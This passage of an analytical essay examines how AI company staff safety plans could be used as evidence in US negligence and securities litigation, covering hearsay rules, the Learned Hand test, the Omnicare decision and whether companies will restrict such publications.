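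Congress could weaken the state laws before it replaces them. In the House, the FRONTIER Act would move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, negotiators were discussing limits on state enforcement and a duty on AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Such a duty would make staff plans more important, because regulators would need evidence of what a reasonable developer does. President Trump has suggested he would not sign new rules for AI.

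### Staff plans as evidence in court

A document that creates no duty can still help prove that a company breached a duty it already had. Suppose criminals use a model stolen from Anthropic to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues Anthropic in a US federal court and offers the Checklist as evidence. Anthropic might object that the essay is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true.

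Rule 801(d)(2)(D) of the Federal Rules of Evidence would probably defeat that objection. It allows an employee's statement to be used as evidence against the company if the employee made it while working there and it concerned a matter within the scope of the job. Bowman was leading safety research at Anthropic when he wrote about what the company should do to be safe. The rule doesn't require Anthropic to have authorised him to speak for it, so his disclaimer that the essay was no firm commitment would not make the essay inadmissible. The disclaimer would matter more when the court decided how much weight to give the essay.

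The time of writing also matters. Jan Leike's posts from 2022 could qualify against OpenAI under this rule because he was working on alignment there, but his posts from 2026 could not because he had moved to Anthropic.

California's state courts have a narrower rule. Under section 1222 of the state's Evidence Code, the company must have authorised the speaker to make statements on the subject for it, so a researcher's disclaimer is a much better defence. An essay like Jakub Pachocki's would be easier to use as evidence against the company, since OpenAI published it and he runs its research.

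Lawyers can avoid the hearsay problem if they offer a plan only to show that the company knew about a risk. For that purpose it doesn't matter whether the author was right, as long as people responsible for the decision had read the warning. If the company gave permission to publish the plan, that is useful evidence that somebody there had read it.

Knowledge matters in negligence cases, where a court asks whether the company took reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed one version of this test as B < PL. Under it, a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose a $20 million audit would remove a 1% chance of a $5 billion loss. PL is $50 million, so the company should pay for the audit. A staff plan can show that an insider considered the audit practical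 and the danger real. If the plan contains no figures, the court must get them elsewhere, and the injured party must still prove that the missing audit caused the loss.

Florida is making a similar argument about what a company knew. In June 2026 the state sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, accusing the company of releasing ChatGPT while knowing it was harmful to users (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). Experts inside and outside the company had allegedly warned it (ConsumerAffairs, *Florida sues OpenAI claiming it's downplaying safety issues*, 2026). The case concerns harm to present users, especially children, so it is a precedent more for arguing from a company's knowledge than for claims about superhuman AI.

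Personal writings have already served as evidence against OpenAI. In Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins, his lawyers used private notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in 2017. Those notes were more useful as evidence than a staff plan would normally be, because Brockman was a defendant and had recorded his thinking about the decision in dispute. Staff who write safety plans are usually not the people who decide to ignore them, and they write with an audience in mind.

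### Statements to investors

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and its shares began trading the following month. If the documents it filed contained a materially false or misleading statement, investors who lost money could sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. A staff plan on a personal site could help show that something Anthropic told investors was misleading, though the plan is not itself one of the filed documents.

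Companies often express safety claims as opinions, such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate". In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a pharmacy company, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but doesn't mention that its lawyers have advised the opposite. A company that praised its safeguards while its safety leaders were warning that the safeguards were inadequate might similarly mislead investors.

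The court also limited this principle by saying that a company need not mention every disagreement, such as the doubts of one junior lawyer whom six senior colleagues have overruled. Anthropic could similarly describe any item in the Checklist as one researcher's view. Courts also tend to treat vague claims, such as a promise to take safety seriously, as corporate boasting that no sensible investor would rely on.

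Publishing a plan can even help the company. If the plan clearly admitted a weakness before investors bought their shares, the company can argue that the investors already knew about it. Evan Hubinger's public admission about the missing plan for superintelligence might help Anthropic in this way. A private memo with the same content would put the company at greater legal risk. Securities law compensates investors for losses, and a company could comply by describing a serious danger accurately and then carrying on as before.

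### Whether companies will stop staff from publishing

A cautious company lawyer has some reason to discourage staff from publishing safety plans. A disclaimer prevents a plan from becoming a promise, but it doesn't reliably keep the plan out of court, and approving publication helps prove that the company knew the plan's contents. SB 53 would not prevent a company from refusing permission, because it protects reports to authorities and certain colleagues, not blog posts.

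But a ban would remove less of the risk than it seems to, because researchers would still write down their concerns in emails and internal memos. The other side in a lawsuit can demand those documents, and the federal rule on employees' statements applies to them too. A ban would also look bad in court if a disaster followed, and would make it harder to recruit researchers who want to speak openly. So far, legal exposure has not silenced OpenAI's senior staff. Pachocki published his warning about unreliable monitoring eight months after SB 53 took effect and three months after Florida sued. Anthropic has not been a public company long enough to show whether its staff will become more guarded.

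Companies are more likely to edit plans than to forbid them. A lawyer can leave the general argument alone and ask the author to remove the company's name, the date by which a safeguard is needed, or the admission that the safeguard doesn't exist yet. The plan would still make its author and employer look thoughtful, but outsiders could no longer use it to judge the company's conduct.

Legislators could reduce this pressure by limiting how courts use such essays. American courts already refuse to treat repairs after an accident as proof of negligence, partly so that owners are not afraid to make them. A similar rule for staff plans would reduce the legal risk to companies when staff write candidly. It would also deprive injured people of evidence that the company had been warned, so it would be worthwhile only if it led staff to publish much more specific plans.
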